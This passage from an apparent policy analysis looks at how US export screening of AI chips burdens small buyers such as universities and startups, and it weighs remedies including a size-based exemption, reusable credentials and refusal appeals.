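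Britain's own nationality check, the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, requires Chinese students to get clearance before they start research in certain sensitive subjects. If a university then barred all Chinese citizens from its cluster, it would go well beyond the US chip rules and might break the Equality Act, which treats nationality as part of race.

### Why fixed costs fall on small orders

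Much of the work of screening is the same for any size of order. A lawyer may charge $20,000 to read an ownership chart, check names against restricted lists and prepare a licence application, whether the customer wants one server or a hundred racks.

Legal work costing $20,000 adds 6.7% to the price of a $300,000 order, but less than 0.007% to the price of a $300 million order. The smaller order is for one server with eight H100s, so the legal work costs $2,500 per chip. The larger order is for about 7,200 Blackwell chips, so it costs less than $3 per chip. Large orders usually need more checking, but even if the lawyer charged ten times as much for the larger one, the bill would be under 0.07% of the price.

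The seller faces the same problem. A distributor that earns a 5% margin makes $15,000 on the small order, so it loses money if it pays for the review itself. At that margin, an order must be at least $400,000 to cover the cost of the review. The distributor could charge the buyer for the review, but refusing the order is simpler, especially if larger customers are waiting.

Screening is less work for repeat buyers. A university that buys one server a year from the same distributor needs a full review only for the first order, and later orders need only a check for changes. A startup making its first purchase has no purchase history, which is a red flag under BIS's 2025 guidance.

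### Researchers' access to computing power

Academics were short of computing power well before Nvidia tightened its checks. In a 2024 survey of 50 researchers at 35 institutions, Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues found that two-thirds rated their satisfaction with computing resources at three out of five or lower. Only about 10% had access to H100s. The sample is small, but it covers several countries.

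In a larger 2025 study, Yuexing Hao and colleagues reviewed 6,517 papers on foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) and surveyed 229 of their first authors. Papers that used more computing power tended to receive more citations. This suggests why researchers care about access to chips, although other advantages of well-funded groups may also explain the difference.

Both studies found that researchers were mainly short of money, and a quicker licence does little for a professor who can't afford a single server. Because the studies predate the 2026 restrictions, they can't show what effect screening has had.

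Khandelwal and colleagues found that most respondents had no budget for renting from cloud companies and relied on their institutions' machines. This weakens the argument that small users can avoid the chip rules by renting. If a licence delays a university's next cluster by six months, its researchers may have no other machines to use.

Public computing programmes help some of them, and each has its own admission checks:

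- The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and other participating countries buy and run supercomputers, gives researchers and startups time on machines such as Jupiter in Germany, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Applicants generally have to be based in the EU or an associated country, describe their project and keep to civilian uses.
- The US National AI Research Resource has run as a pilot since January 2024. It is for researchers and educators based in the United States.
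- The IndiaAI Mission subsidises time on chips that private companies own. In 2025 it had more than 38,000 chips and charged about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. It serves Indian startups, universities, students and public bodies.

These programmes mainly ask where the applicant is based and what the project is for, so a Chinese student at a German university might get EuroHPC time through that university. The Brazilian university generally could not lead a project under any of them. Brazil's 2024 AI plan includes a national supercomputer, but if the government builds it with American chips, the supplier will now need a licence for those chips too.

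### How exposed small buyers are

There is a good case that screening barely affects small buyers. The remote-access threshold of about 760 H100s is far above what most research groups will ever use, though it may be low for a data centre. A startup without a Chinese parent can buy or rent chips as before if it is outside the countries that need a licence.

The opposing argument is based on how sellers are likely to behave rather than on what the law requires. A seller earns little from a single server and could be liable if it fails to notice that a buyer has a Chinese parent company. Banks in a similar position dropped whole classes of small customers. A check with a modest rate of false alarms will also flag many more honest buyers than smugglers, and a small distributor may not pay to have flagged buyers reviewed again.

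The government's approach may add to this caution. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, published by the US think tank CSIS, says the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry. A seller that can't get a quick answer about an unusual customer has more reason to refuse the sale.

How much screening affects buyers probably depends on where they are and what they buy. A European startup renting 20 chips will probably face no more than an extra form. A university in Brazil or Thailand that wants its own cluster faces a new obstacle. Small companies with Chinese founders or investors are the most likely to suffer from sellers' excessive caution, since each seller has to decide how much weight to give a Chinese name on the ownership chart. No public figures exist on refusals of this kind, and startups that want to raise money have good reason not to disclose them.

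### Remedies for small buyers

#### An exemption by size

The US government's AI Diffusion Rule included an exemption for small orders called Low Processing Performance (LPP). *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a US government notice, describes LPP as covering quantities well below what is needed to train the most advanced models. The November rule removed several of the AI Diffusion Rule's licence exceptions, almost certainly including LPP.

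The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* allowed each buyer to receive up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year without a licence, equal to about 1,700 H100s, unless the buyer, its headquarters or its ultimate parent was in a D:5 country or Macau. The buyer had to sign a statement that it was within the limit and would not pass the chips to a forbidden user, and the seller had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. Companies with the same ultimate parent shared one limit, so a group couldn't get more chips by ordering through subsidiaries.

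The Brazilian university's 64 chips would have used less than 4% of its allowance. But LPP excluded sales through distributors, where many small buyers get their servers. A new version would help these buyers much more if it allowed distributors that report their sales.

The main objection is that smugglers would split orders between shell companies. Under LPP's high limit, 30 shells could have obtained about 51,000 H100s a year. A limit of 1.5 million TPP would still cover the university, but a smuggler would need about 18 shells to buy as much as one shell could have under LPP. BIS could also require a named site for each purchase and look for several buyers at the same address.

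#### Reusable credentials

A university's ownership rarely changes, so it makes little sense for every distributor to investigate it from scratch. An independent body could check the university's legal status, parent, site and research partners once a year and issue a certificate that any seller could read. The seller would still have to ask about each order, and under current law the seller would remain liable if the certificate was wrong about the parent.

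Cloud providers could identify academic users through eduGAIN, an existing network that links national academic login systems so that researchers can use their home university's account to reach services elsewhere. It can confirm that someone belongs to a university, but not who owns a startup or what a researcher will do with the chips. Providers that used it could spend their time checking ownership and intended use.

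#### Reasons and appeals

A company has more rights when BIS refuses it a licence than when Nvidia refuses it a sale. Before BIS denies a licence, it normally tells the applicant why, as far as national security allows, and gives it 20 days to respond. The applicant can then appeal within 45 days. These rights belong to the applicant, usually the seller, so a foreign university depends on whether its distributor is willing to contest the denial.

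Vendors could offer something similar for their own decisions. In a refusal letter, a vendor might explain whether the problem was ownership, intended use, the site or a shortage of chips, and whether the refusal was based on the law or on company policy. The buyer would then know whether to change its structure, apply for a licence or try another vendor, such as AMD. Someone outside the sales team could review an appeal within 30 days.

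Detailed reasons for a refusal could teach smugglers how to pass next time. A broad category would reveal much less, and a vendor that suspects a crime could withhold even that. The startup with the Delaware parent needs to know only that the vendor doubts where the startup is headquartered, so that it can respond with evidence.
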